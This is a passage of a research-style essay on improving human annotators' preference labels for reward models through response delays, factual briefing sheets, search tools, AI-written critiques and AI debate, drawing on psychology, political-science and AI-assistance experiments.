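| Result as published (95% interval) | $g$ = 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) | OR = 1.18 (1.10 to 1.26) |
| The same result as $g$ | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| Rule-based answers on intuition, if 50% give them after reflection | 53% (50 to 55%) | 54% (52 to 56%) |

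The last figure comes from multiplying odds of 1, which is 50 percent, by 1.18. The resulting odds of 1.18 correspond to a probability of $1.18/2.18$, or 54 percent.

The estimates are only about one percentage point apart, and their intervals largely overlap. The larger analysis has a narrower interval that excludes zero, while Rehren's just includes it ($p$ = 0.057). Most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a result that narrowly misses statistical significance with one that clearly reaches it.

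Rehren found few small published experiments with results against Greene's prediction, although chance alone should have produced some. Researchers may have left these results unpublished. Correcting for this moved his estimate to −0.02 with one method and to −0.11 with another, which is known to overcorrect. However, experiments that passed a check on whether their manipulation worked gave a slightly larger effect of 0.11, so weak manipulations may have lowered his estimate. *Intuitive deontology?* draws on a wider search, but if selective publication also affected the studies it pools, its figure of 54 percent is too high.

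It hardly matters to a developer which analysis is closer to the truth. A shift from 54 to 50 percent is so small that a trial with one judgment per person would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Results also vary a good deal around the average, and Rehren attributes about 81 percent of the total variation to differences between effects within the same study. The same people may respond to time differently from one dilemma to the next, as they seem to have done for Tinghög and colleagues. A delay that has no effect on average could still matter for a particular type of question, and a developer can't predict the direction of the effect from the theory.

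### Cooperation, and the people who miss the deadline

Participants have nothing at stake in moral dilemmas, but economic games test whether time changes how people treat others when generosity costs them money. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more to a common pot than people who had to wait ten seconds. Rand later explained such findings by proposing that cooperation becomes a habit because it usually benefits people in daily life, and that they need to reflect to notice when selfishness would benefit them more.

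In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published a preregistered replication by 21 laboratories. About two-thirds of the people under time pressure missed the ten-second deadline. With everyone included, the hurried and unhurried groups contributed almost the same amount. When the researchers excluded people who had broken the time limits, as the original study had, the hurried group contributed about ten percentage points more.

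The second comparison is misleading because the third of people who beat the tight deadline were not a random sample of those who faced it. They may read faster, find the game easier to understand, or already be inclined to cooperate. Far fewer people in the waiting group broke the rule, so dropping the rule-breakers left groups made up of different kinds of people. A labelling project would have the same problem if it gave some annotators a delay and then discarded those who seemed not to use it. The remaining annotators would be more patient, and their labels might differ for that reason alone.

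A later meta-analysis by Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled 82 cooperation experiments and found a small positive effect of intuition. Without the six experiments that prompted people to rely on emotion, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants can also infer from such instructions what the experimenter hopes to see, and paid annotators have at least as much reason to do so.

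Intuition seems to have a clearer effect on lying. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* pooled 73 effects and found that encouraging intuition made more people lie for their own benefit when the victim was abstract. If half of people would lie after reflection, about 59 percent would lie on intuition. The paper found no significant effect when the lie harmed a concrete person. People's first reactions are therefore not consistently kinder or more selfish than their considered ones.

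### What people do with the time

Time may matter less than what people think about. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) tested this in Düsseldorf with a game in which two players each choose to cooperate with or exploit the other, and can then pay to punish their partner. The researchers focused mainly on moral punishment, in which a player who cooperated punishes a partner who didn't.

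*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* reports that, in its first experiment, time pressure reduced moral punishment, increased the punishment of cooperative partners, and made people more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game. Hurrying seems to have made punishment less purposeful. In the second experiment, pauses for deliberation increased moral punishment. These results suggest that reflection makes people more willing to uphold fairness at their own expense, though the effect may depend on what they reflect on. In the third experiment, the researchers asked people to deliberate about either fairness or their own interest, and those who deliberated about their own interest punished less.

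Both groups reflected before judging, but on different things. Developers should expect different labels when they ask annotators to "think about whether users would like this" than when they ask them to "think about whether this is true", even if the delay is the same.

Research on moral dilemmas gives further reason to look at the content of reflection. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. The experiments used 48 dilemmas that varied the benefits and harms of acting, and whether a moral rule forbade the action or called for it. This let the researchers measure attention to rules separately from attention to consequences. Ordinary trolley cases can't separate the two because following the rule always means giving up the better outcome.

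In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons for their answers paid more attention to moral rules than people who relied on intuition. They paid more attention to consequences in only one experiment. Greene's theory would predict nearly the opposite. Time spent didn't consistently account for the effect, and people who reflected on their intuitions instead of their reasons didn't show it. The experimenters didn't control which reasons people thought of, so it is unclear what kind of reasoning made the difference.

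An experiment published in the *Quarterly Journal of Experimental Psychology* in 2023 separated waiting from reasoning more directly. Delay alone did not change people's moral judgments, but reasoning about the opposing view could. This may be because people tend to look for reasons on the side they already favour unless prompted to do otherwise. The mouse-tracking data on annotators offer weak evidence of the same tendency, since readers kept returning to the answer they ended up choosing.

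In the assisted-dying example, an annotator who prefers the chatbot that states its view could spend a minute rehearsing why that view is correct. Asking the annotator for the best reason to prefer the other answer would at least raise the question of whether a chatbot should take sides. But the request also pushes annotators away from their first choice. Some will switch because they take it as a hint that they were wrong, so a switch doesn't by itself show that their second choice is better.

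### When a question has a right answer

The benefit of delay is clearer when people can find the right answer by thinking. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, used six short puzzles that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five.

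The researchers randomly divided 598 online participants into three groups. One group worked at its own pace, one had 30 seconds per puzzle, and one could not enter an answer for the first 60 seconds. Their fitted regression implies the following shares of answers:

| | 30-second limit | Own pace | 60-second lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36% | 43% | 49% |
| The tempting wrong answer | 44% | 43% | 39% |
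| Some other wrong answer | 20% | 14% | 12% |

The deadline hardly changed the number of tempting errors. It mostly replaced correct answers with other mistakes, so the hurried participants seem to have been more confused than intuitive. This is a problem for the moral experiments too, because someone who answers a trolley dilemma in a hurry may not have properly understood it, and there is no equivalent set of other wrong answers that would reveal the confusion.

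The middle column matters most to a developer because annotators normally work at their own pace. The relevant gain from a delay is therefore the rise from 43 to 49 percent, about half the gap between the deadline and the lock. Many moral experiments compare only the two extremes, so they may overstate what a delay would add to ordinary labelling. The evidence for this smaller gain is also weaker. When Bilancini and colleagues counted correct answers per person, the lock's advantage over free pace was not quite significant ($p$ = 0.06), while its advantage over the deadline was clear. In an exploratory analysis, the lock helped men but not women.

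### Setting a delay in a labelling interface

A delay should begin when the annotator has finished reading. If two medical answers take 90 seconds to read, a button that unlocks 60 seconds after the page loads gives a careful annotator no extra time to think and only annoys a careless one. The interface could show both answers, ask the annotator to confirm they have read them, and then lock the button for 30 or 60 seconds. Some annotators will confirm at once, so the developer should estimate the reading time from the length of the text and start the lock only after that time has passed. Both answers should stay on screen throughout so that the delay doesn't test the annotator's memory.

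These experiments don't support a particular delay, but Suter and Hertwig's results give little reason to start with minutes. A pilot could compare no delay, 15 seconds and 60 seconds, somewhat like a 2018 Oxford project that collected fast, medium and slow answers to the same questions. Since annotators are paid for waiting, the longer delay would have to improve the labels to justify its cost. Sleeping on a question is a different process, and experiments that last seconds or minutes provide little evidence about it.

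Developers could also give annotators a task to do while they wait, and test whether it helps. One randomly chosen group could work at its own pace, a second could wait, and a third could wait the same time while writing one sentence in favour of the answer they are inclined to reject. If only the third group's labels differ from those of the self-paced group, the developer has learned that waiting alone is not enough. To measure individual changes as well as averages, the developer can ask each group for an answer before this stage and again after it, using the self-paced group to control for the effect of being asked twice. As in the cooperation studies, the main comparison should keep all annotators in their assigned groups, including those who ignored the delay.

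Checking that annotators used the extra time to think can be difficult. Rehren found that experimenters most often check their manipulation by comparing response times between groups. That is reasonable when annotators are told to think carefully, but a locked button guarantees longer times whether or not they think. The developer can learn more by recording whether annotators scroll back to the answers or switch to another window during the lock, and whether they click within a second of the button unlocking. A quick click doesn't prove inattention, since the annotator may have decided during the wait. Annotators can also report how they decided. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, offer self-report measures of reliance on rules, cost–benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation, although annotators who know they are supposed to deliberate may overstate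 how much they did.

The most informative check is a set of comparisons with known errors that a careful reader can find without outside knowledge. For example, a medical answer might tell the user to take a tablet twice a day in its first paragraph and once a day in its last. If the delayed group catches more of these errors than the self-paced group, the extra time is helping. If it doesn't, there is little reason to think the same annotators used their time well on harder comparisons.

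None of these experiments used AI outputs, so applying their results to annotation takes some judgment. The puzzle results are most relevant to faults that annotators can detect by reading the prompt and response, such as a contradiction, a wrong sum or an ignored part of the request. A short delay plausibly helps annotators catch these faults, perhaps more than it helps with the puzzles, because annotators often skip the later parts of long answers. It would do little in the blood-pressure example, where annotators lack a fact they need.

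For judgments of value, the moral experiments suggest that a delay alone would make little difference to the reward model. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses log-odds, an odds ratio of 1.18 would change the gap between two outputs' scores by $\ln 1.18$, or about 0.17, whatever the starting split. A 70–30 majority would shrink to about 66–34. The majority preference could reverse only for pairs within about four percentage points of an even split, and annotators would often answer these pairs differently a second time even without a delay.

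## Giving annotators facts and arguments

A developer could tell annotators in one sentence that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, which they wouldn't learn just by waiting. Political scientists and economists have studied for decades how opinions change when people learn relevant facts, mostly about taxes, crime and public spending. A new fact sometimes changes many opinions, but more often it changes people's factual beliefs and has little effect on what they want.

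### Three ways to estimate informed opinion

Researchers can estimate what people would say if they knew more without informing anyone. Larry Bartels did this for votes in American presidential elections in 1996, and Scott Althaus did it for policy questions in 1998. They used surveys that recorded people's opinions, backgrounds and knowledge of politics. A simplified version of their model is

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta K + \gamma D + \delta KD$$

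where $P$ is the probability that someone supports a policy, $K$ is their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and $D$ is a background characteristic such as income. The last term allows knowledge to push rich and poor people in different directions. After fitting the model, the researcher sets $K$ to 1 for everyone, leaves their backgrounds alone, and calculates the new level of support.

Bartels estimated that the average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been if the voter had been fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Althaus found that ignorance made the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

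A developer could do the same with preference labels by giving each annotator a short medical quiz. Suppose a quarter of annotators pass, and B, the sound answer in the blood-pressure example, is preferred by 80 percent of those who pass but only 40 percent of those who fail. Overall support for B is then 50 percent, and if background makes no difference, the model estimates informed support at 80 percent. But those who pass may be nurses, or may have watched a parent recover from a stroke, and a fact sheet wouldn't give other annotators that experience. The model also gives only a group estimate, since no annotator has reconsidered their judgment.

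Experiments avoid the first problem by giving a fact to people chosen at random. *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) combined such experiments with ordinary survey analysis and found that many Americans would hold different political views if they knew specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid. Ignorance of these facts affected views most among people who knew the most about politics in general, so developers shouldn't assume that well-educated annotators don't need a fact sheet.

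Hundreds of experiments now follow this pattern. Careful ones measure what people want, as well as what they believe before and after receiving the fact. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews the methods and recommends ways to measure beliefs and to deal with participants who guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

People may also need help using the information. In the 1980s, the Dutch researchers Willem Saris and Peter Neijens developed the *choice questionnaire*, which they used in a national debate about how the Netherlands should generate electricity. Respondents see several options and read experts' estimates of the likely consequences of each. They rate how good or bad each consequence would be before choosing an option.

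An annotator could go through the blood-pressure example in the same way. The consequences of A might include "the user feels encouraged" and "the user's blood pressure rises without their noticing." If the annotator rates these +3 and −8, and gives B's consequences a total of +4, B scores nine points higher. An annotator who still prefers A can keep that choice, but has at least seen the conflict. The method suits judgments that depend on consequences, but is a poor fit for judgments about tone and for people who think a chatbot should never take sides, whatever the consequences. Whoever lists the consequences also has considerable influence over the result.

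### When beliefs change and preferences don't

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) ran one of the best-known information experiments, with 3,741 Americans on an online platform for paid tasks. A randomly chosen group entered their household income and saw where they stood in the national distribution. They also saw what they would have earned if everyone had shared equally in economic growth since 1980, and a chart showing that growth had been faster when top tax rates were high. A final slide told them that the estate tax, a tax on inheritances, affected only the largest 0.1 percent of estates. The control group answered the questions without seeing any of this information.

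| Opinion | Control group | Effect of the information | Effect as a share of the gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10.4 points | 36% |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74.0% | +5.0 points | 11% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69.0% | +3.3 points | 10% |
| Raise the estate tax | 17.1% | +35.7 points | 204% |

The information made people much more worried about inequality but hardly changed their views on most policies. Their preferred tax rate for the richest 1 percent rose by less than one percentage point. But support for raising the estate tax tripled, and this effect had barely changed when the researchers surveyed people again a month later.

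Pooled results suggest that the estate tax is the exception. *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution*, an OECD working paper, combines 84 information treatments from 36 studies and reports a sizeable effect on people's perceptions of inequality and their concern about it, but a rather small one on how much redistribution they want. Of the 185 estimates from 59 studies in a 2024 review by Marino and colleagues, 23 percent showed a significant rise in support for redistribution, 14 percent a significant fall, and 63 percent neither. Such a count can understate the effect of information, because a small study may miss a real effect.

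Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026) used that count in an experiment, reported in *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* They surveyed 3,066 people in Germany and told some of them that 63 percent of the estimates showed no effect on support for redistribution. The share who thought that such information mostly has no effect rose from 46 to 63 percent, but support for government information campaigns about inequality did not fall on any of five measures, which included donations and newsletter subscriptions as well as stated opinions.

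The reasons people gave help explain this. When the researchers asked why it matters whether the public is well informed, about 40 percent of respondents described information as essential to democracy. Someone who thinks citizens have a right to the facts has no reason to change their mind on learning that the facts rarely alter anyone's politics. Changing a belief changes a preference roughly in proportion to how much the preference depends on that belief, and for these people the dependence was close to zero.

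In other cases the belief matters, but people don't connect it to the choice in front of them. In a further experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues evoked empathy for families at the poverty line, which made people more concerned about poverty but barely changed their views on policy. When the researchers also showed people what the minimum wage and food stamps provide to such families, support for the minimum wage and most of the poverty programmes rose. The fact about the estate tax didn't need this extra explanation, because people could see directly from it who would pay.

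Distrust can keep a fact from changing someone's judgment. People may disbelieve the fact because they distrust its source, or believe it but distrust whoever would act on it. Kuziemko and colleagues found evidence for the second effect. Asking people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout lowered their trust in government and reduced their support for most anti-poverty programmes, without much changing their views about the extent of poverty. An annotator might likewise accept every fact in a briefing but reject an answer that says "ask your doctor" because their own doctor never listens.

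Political scientists have often argued that people resist facts that threaten their existing views, a tendency called motivated reasoning. This explanation now looks weaker. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) cites recent work in which people usually move towards the evidence, even on contentious topics. In one study, *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, Stagnaro and Amsalem (2025) recruited 1,011 people and gave a randomly chosen group facts both for and against gun control. People in that group learned facts that went against their initial views as well as facts that supported them, and their attitudes became more moderate. The effect was still visible a month later. The study's published peer reviews point out that participants had an incentive to learn, which a labelling project would have to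 provide too.

Annotators can also forget facts, though the effects lasted a month for the estate tax and gun control. Forgetting matters little when an annotator gives a label a minute after reading the sheet, but it matters more if the developer expects one briefing to improve a whole month's work.

A small net change can also hide opposite reactions. According to the OECD paper, people who learn that they are poorer than they thought tend to want more redistribution, while those who learn that they are richer tend to want less.

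Most of these experiments concern political questions on which people may have held views for years. Few annotators are likely to be that attached to one of two medical answers. In the blood-pressure example, as with the estate tax, the missing fact bears directly on the choice, so providing it would probably have a large effect. Facts and arguments would probably have a smaller effect on judgments about whether a chatbot should state a view about assisted dying.

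### Letting annotators look things up

A developer can also let annotators find the facts themselves. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested this while building reward models at Skywork AI. Their annotators checked existing preference data under three conditions. Some pairs came with only the conversation and the two answers. Others also came with attributes written by a language model: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer should have, and a guideline for judging that particular pair. For the remaining pairs, annotators followed a full protocol that also let them use search engines and leading language models. They had to search when checking facts and could not leave the decision entirely to a language model.

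The researchers then trained a reward model on the data from each condition and tested each model on several benchmarks. The score is roughly the percentage of test cases in which the model gives the higher rating to the answer labeled better in the benchmark.

| Training data | Average score | Gain over the starting model | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | | |
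| Added pairs checked with the conversation and answers alone | 71.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Added pairs checked with attributes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Added pairs checked with attributes, search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The same annotators worked on a different set of pairs in each condition, so the experiment can't show how many judgments the tools changed. Before the test, Liu and colleagues trained reward models on each set and found that the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 points is within that range, and the further 0.7 from the attributes is barely outside it. Only the 2.1 points from the last step are clearly larger.

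For questions with right or wrong answers, a higher benchmark score is decent evidence that the data became more accurate. Liu and colleagues classed about three-quarters of their data as objective, and several of the benchmarks test mathematics, code or factual knowledge. But better judgments may not explain the whole gain. Annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide between, and removing the most ambiguous pairs may also have improved the data. And where a benchmark relies on a language model's ratings, annotators who consult similar models could match those ratings more closely without judging better.

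The score is even weaker evidence about whether these are the annotators' own considered preferences. Annotators had to follow the guideline for each pair, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail to capture minority views. Liu and colleagues also prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs. To save time, they had language models mark many of the objective answers correct or incorrect before an annotator saw them. An annotator who sees that verdict first is subject to anchoring, a pull toward an opinion they have already seen, whatever its merit.

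A separate comparison suggests that the tools help more with objective judgments than with subjective ones. The researchers relabelled pairs from their human-verified reference set in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels. People working without language models matched the original labels on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones. People working with language models matched them on 87 and 77 percent. Annotators had also used language models to produce the original labels, so even the six-point gain on objective pairs may partly reflect the similarity of the methods.

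In the blood-pressure example, an annotator who searched online would probably find the missing fact in under a minute. Letting annotators search makes sense when the pairs cover thousands of subjects and nobody could write a briefing for each. But different annotators will find different pages, so the developer should log the searches to keep a record of what information the labels reflect. A fixed sheet takes more work to prepare, but it gives every annotator the same information.

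### Writing a briefing

The choice of facts matters as much as their accuracy. Kuziemko and colleagues chose information they thought would move people towards redistribution, because they wanted to find out whether anything could. Their estate-tax slide also presented the tax as good for social mobility, which is closer to an argument than a fact. When they removed the emotional content, the information raised support for the tax by half instead of tripling it. A developer who wants informed labels needs to separate facts from arguments, and shouldn't choose either by how many people they persuade.

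For a medical question, a pharmacist could write the sheet from the user's question alone, before seeing the two answers, which makes them less likely to write a verdict on either answer by accident. A second expert could then compare the sheet with both answers and add any missing facts that either one relies on. If annotators have authority over the question, as they might in the assisted-dying example, the company shouldn't choose the arguments by itself. People who favour each answer should write the arguments for it, much as opposing advocates review the briefing books in deliberative polls.

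Giving both sides equal space is the right rule for arguments about values but a bad one for facts. If strong evidence shows that people can have high blood pressure and feel well, giving half the sheet to doubts about this would mislead annotators. The writer should still include true statements that support the weaker answer.

When a sheet presents two sides, half the annotators should read one side first and half the other. Suppose 58 percent choose an answer when its arguments come first and 50 percent when they come second. The average is 54 percent, and the eight-point gap measures how much the order affects their choices.

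Longer material can also lead more people to drop out. In the experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues, 20 percent of the people assigned to receive the information dropped out, against 9 percent of the control group. Their later experiments used shorter treatments and found almost no difference in dropout. A sheet of 100 to 200 words is a reasonable starting point for a single pair. To match the reading time, the comparison group could read an equally long sheet on an unrelated subject.

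Some annotators will skim the sheet. Kuziemko and colleagues asked six comprehension questions, and over 74 percent of people got at least five right. Such questions should test the facts, and annotators should never be asked which answer the facts support. Asking annotators how likely they think each statement is to be true also helps, because people can repeat a fact correctly without believing it. Annotators who fail the comprehension questions should see the sheet again but stay in the main comparison, as should those who ignore a delay.

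Even attentive annotators may change their answers because they can guess what the developer wants. Developers can test for this by asking the same people about a new pair some days later, in a batch that seems unrelated to the briefing. If the briefing no longer affects their answers, they may have been trying to please the developer, or they may have forgotten the fact.

### Two information sheets

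A sheet for the blood-pressure example might read:

> **Blood-pressure drugs.** High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so people can feel well while it damages their heart, brain or kidneys. Treatment lowers the risk of stroke and heart attack. A normal reading during treatment may mean the drug is working, and blood pressure often rises again after people stop. Stopping some of these drugs suddenly can be dangerous. The drugs can cause side effects such as dizziness. Some people can safely reduce or stop them, for example after losing weight, and a prescriber can plan this and check their readings.

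The sheet helps B because the facts support B. It is still fair to A, since it includes the fact that some people can stop the drug and leaves the annotator to judge tone. A suitable comprehension question would be "Can someone feel well while their blood pressure is too high?" If two competent pharmacists disagreed about a sentence in the sheet, they could settle it by checking the medical evidence.

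The assisted-dying example needs a different kind of sheet:

> **Chatbots and contested laws.** Some countries allow doctors to help certain patients die, and others forbid it. A user has asked a chatbot for its view. Please judge how the chatbot should respond, not whether the law should change. One argument for stating a view is that the user asked a direct question and may want a direct answer. Another is that readers can challenge an open view more easily than a slant hidden in a summary. One argument against taking a side is that one chatbot can talk to millions of people and might sway many of them the same way. Another is that users can weigh the arguments and reach their own view.

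The opening paragraph may be the most useful part, because it separates the question about the chatbot from the question about the law. Each side gets 27 words, but the sheet still isn't neutral, because "millions of people" is vivid and nothing on the other side matches it. The writer could add that chatbots have changed some people's political preferences in experiments, which favours the reserved answer, or that even a summary of both sides involves choices about what to include, which favours the open one. Both statements are true, and the writer has no equivalent of a medical textbook to consult when deciding what belongs on the sheet.

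It is also hard to word the arguments neutrally. Many opponents of the practice call it "assisted suicide", and a critic of the reserved answer would describe it as dodging the question. Even giving two arguments per side assumes that both positions have two good ones.

The developer can at least test a draft sheet for bias. People who favour each answer could read it and guess which answer the writer prefers. If both groups name the same one, the draft probably favours that answer. In a stronger test, two teams independently write complete sheets, and the developer randomly assigns each annotator one of them. If 60 percent choose the reserved answer after reading one sheet and 45 percent after reading the other, the developer doesn't have a single informed majority to train on. The dataset should then record which sheet each annotator read and include the text of both.

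## Showing annotators critiques written by AI

A pharmacist can write a sheet for one question, but a preference dataset may cover thousands of subjects. A language model can comment on every pair. Usually, the model reads the prompt and an output and lists the output's faults, and the annotator checks each fault before giving a label.

Showing annotators AI-written critiques should help when a fault is easier to check than to find. If a long answer gives two different doses, an annotator may miss the contradiction but can confirm it in seconds once a critique points to both sentences. Other faults are harder to check. A critique might point out that answer A in the blood-pressure example treats feeling well as a sign that the user can stop the drug. The annotator can see that A does this, but still needs to know why it is a mistake, and may accept the critique without checking.

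### Critiques, verdicts, evidence and debate

A critique is only one kind of help that a model can give. The alternatives leave the annotator with more or less to decide:

| Form of help | What the annotator might see in the blood-pressure example | What is left to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | "Answer A treats feeling well as a sign that the drug is unnecessary." | Whether this is a fault, and how much it matters |
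| Verdict with an explanation | "Answer B is better, because stopping the tablets could be dangerous." | Whether to accept the verdict |
| Quoted evidence | A sentence from a medical website about high blood pressure having no symptoms | What the sentence implies for each answer |
| Debate | One model argues for A and another for B, and each replies to the other | Which side has the better case |

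These can overlap. A critique that lists only A's faults comes close to a verdict for B, and a debater may quote evidence.

### More faults found, and lower ratings

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested model-written critiques of summaries. Annotators at OpenAI read a question about one aspect of a story or article, such as its setting, and an answer of up to a paragraph, then listed as many faults in the answer as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's predictions of their helpfulness. These annotators could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15 percent of those they adopted.

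Some answers came from the same model that wrote the critiques. People wrote the others, and made some of them misleading by deliberately including a subtle fault. The person who wrote each misleading answer later checked whether annotators had found the fault and whether their other complaints were valid.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written answers in which annotators found a fault | 54% | 78% |
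| Average rating of model-written answers, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted faults found in misleading answers | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported faults that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid faults reported per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques hardly changed how long the task took. In an earlier test, annotators spent about 6.3 minutes on an answer whether they saw eight critiques or none.

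The lower average rating isn't necessarily more accurate. The largest increase was in minor faults, and a long list can make a small problem look serious. In one example from the paper, the model wrote five critiques of one summary, all about the spelling of "principles." An annotator who lowers the rating a little for each critique would penalize one spelling mistake five times.

The planted faults are better evidence that critiques helped. These answers really were misleading, and annotators without critiques missed the fault nearly three times out of four. But the figures in the table imply that invalid complaints also rose, from about 0.23 per answer without critiques to 0.39 with them. Nobody independently measured the quality of the model-written answers, so we can't tell whether 4.9 was closer to the truth than 5.6.

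Critiques that lower an answer's rating change a preference label only if they change which answer looks better. If they lower both answers' ratings by 0.7 points, the label stays the same.

Saunders and colleagues initially tried to test this directly. They treated the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the right answer and measured whether critiques brought a single annotator closer to it. Critiques written by people led to a significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. The annotators did work faster. The test could also somewhat understate the benefit of critiques, since an annotator who used one to catch a fault that all five people had missed would have been marked wrong. This experiment is closer to ordinary preference labelling than their better-known one.

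### CriticGPT and invented faults

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to write critiques pointing out bugs in ChatGPT's code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT through RLHF. Because the contractors had inserted the bugs themselves, they could easily tell whether a critique mentioned them.

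Contractors who reviewed code with bugs inserted by others caught far fewer of those bugs than CriticGPT did. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes didn't know the code library involved. On bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But a person had already found these bugs once, so they were easier to find than bugs that people miss.

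CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist or hardly mattered. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir." The function checked only whether the file's path began with those characters, so a file in a folder with a similar name could pass. CriticGPT found this security hole, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for anything else.

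Longer critiques catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of comments}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ favours longer lists. They don't know which setting produces the best preference labels. Finding out would mean collecting a separate dataset and training a separate system for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

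Contractors also edited draft critiques written by CriticGPT. The edited critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than people's. Contractors removed many comments and added new ones less often, so they helped more by screening CriticGPT's comments than by finding problems it had missed.

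The researchers also ran a version of CriticGPT on ordinary ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless." When it reported a problem, someone reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time.

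The 6 percent resembles a re-ask control, with a second person in place of the first. But the 24 percent includes only answers in which the model had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average. Some of the 18-point gap may therefore come from selecting weak answers, and some from reviewers accepting false critiques. A fairer test would use only answers the model had flagged and randomly show or hide the critique.

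McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people choose between two outputs. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers had generated many solutions to find one that passed, and they suspect that a model needing so many attempts was too weak to spot the remaining bugs. The critic was an early version, and a stronger one might do better. But in both OpenAI studies, the evidence that critiques help people find faults is much stronger than the evidence that they help people choose the better answer.

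### Two models arguing opposite sides

A single AI critic can mislead an annotator unchallenged. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, the judge should be able to reach the right verdict without knowing the subject as well as the debaters.

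Experiments with human judges have had mixed results on whether debate helps. In most of them, judges answered questions about short stories they hadn't read, so that the debaters knew more than the judges but the answers could be checked against the text. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write arguments for a right and a wrong answer, but reading these didn't make judges more accurate, even with counter-arguments added. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate over several rounds, and judges did better than when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and also found that debate helped. According to McAleese and colleagues, judges in that study were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

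Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, read the work of Parrish and Michael as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. This can't be the whole explanation, since Parrish's judges hadn't read the full stories either. The longer exchanges may have mattered, or debate may have looked better because it was compared with an adviser who is often wrong rather than with no help.

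The blood-pressure example has some of the features that favour debate. The annotator lacks a fact, and a debater for B could supply it and quote a medical source. The debater for A would struggle to reply. In the assisted-dying example, no text settles whether a chatbot should state its view. Debate could show the annotator arguments they hadn't considered, but their choice might then depend on which model argued more skilfully.

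### Showing evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined which parts of a model's help are useful. Their raters judged whether single sentences in answers from Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI system split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed on the verdict.

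The AI system was correct on 87.7 percent of the 1,918 sentences, while the majority vote of several unassisted raters was correct on 80.6 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, the raters were correct on 71.3 percent and the system on 60.5 percent. Using the human verdict for these sentences and the AI verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

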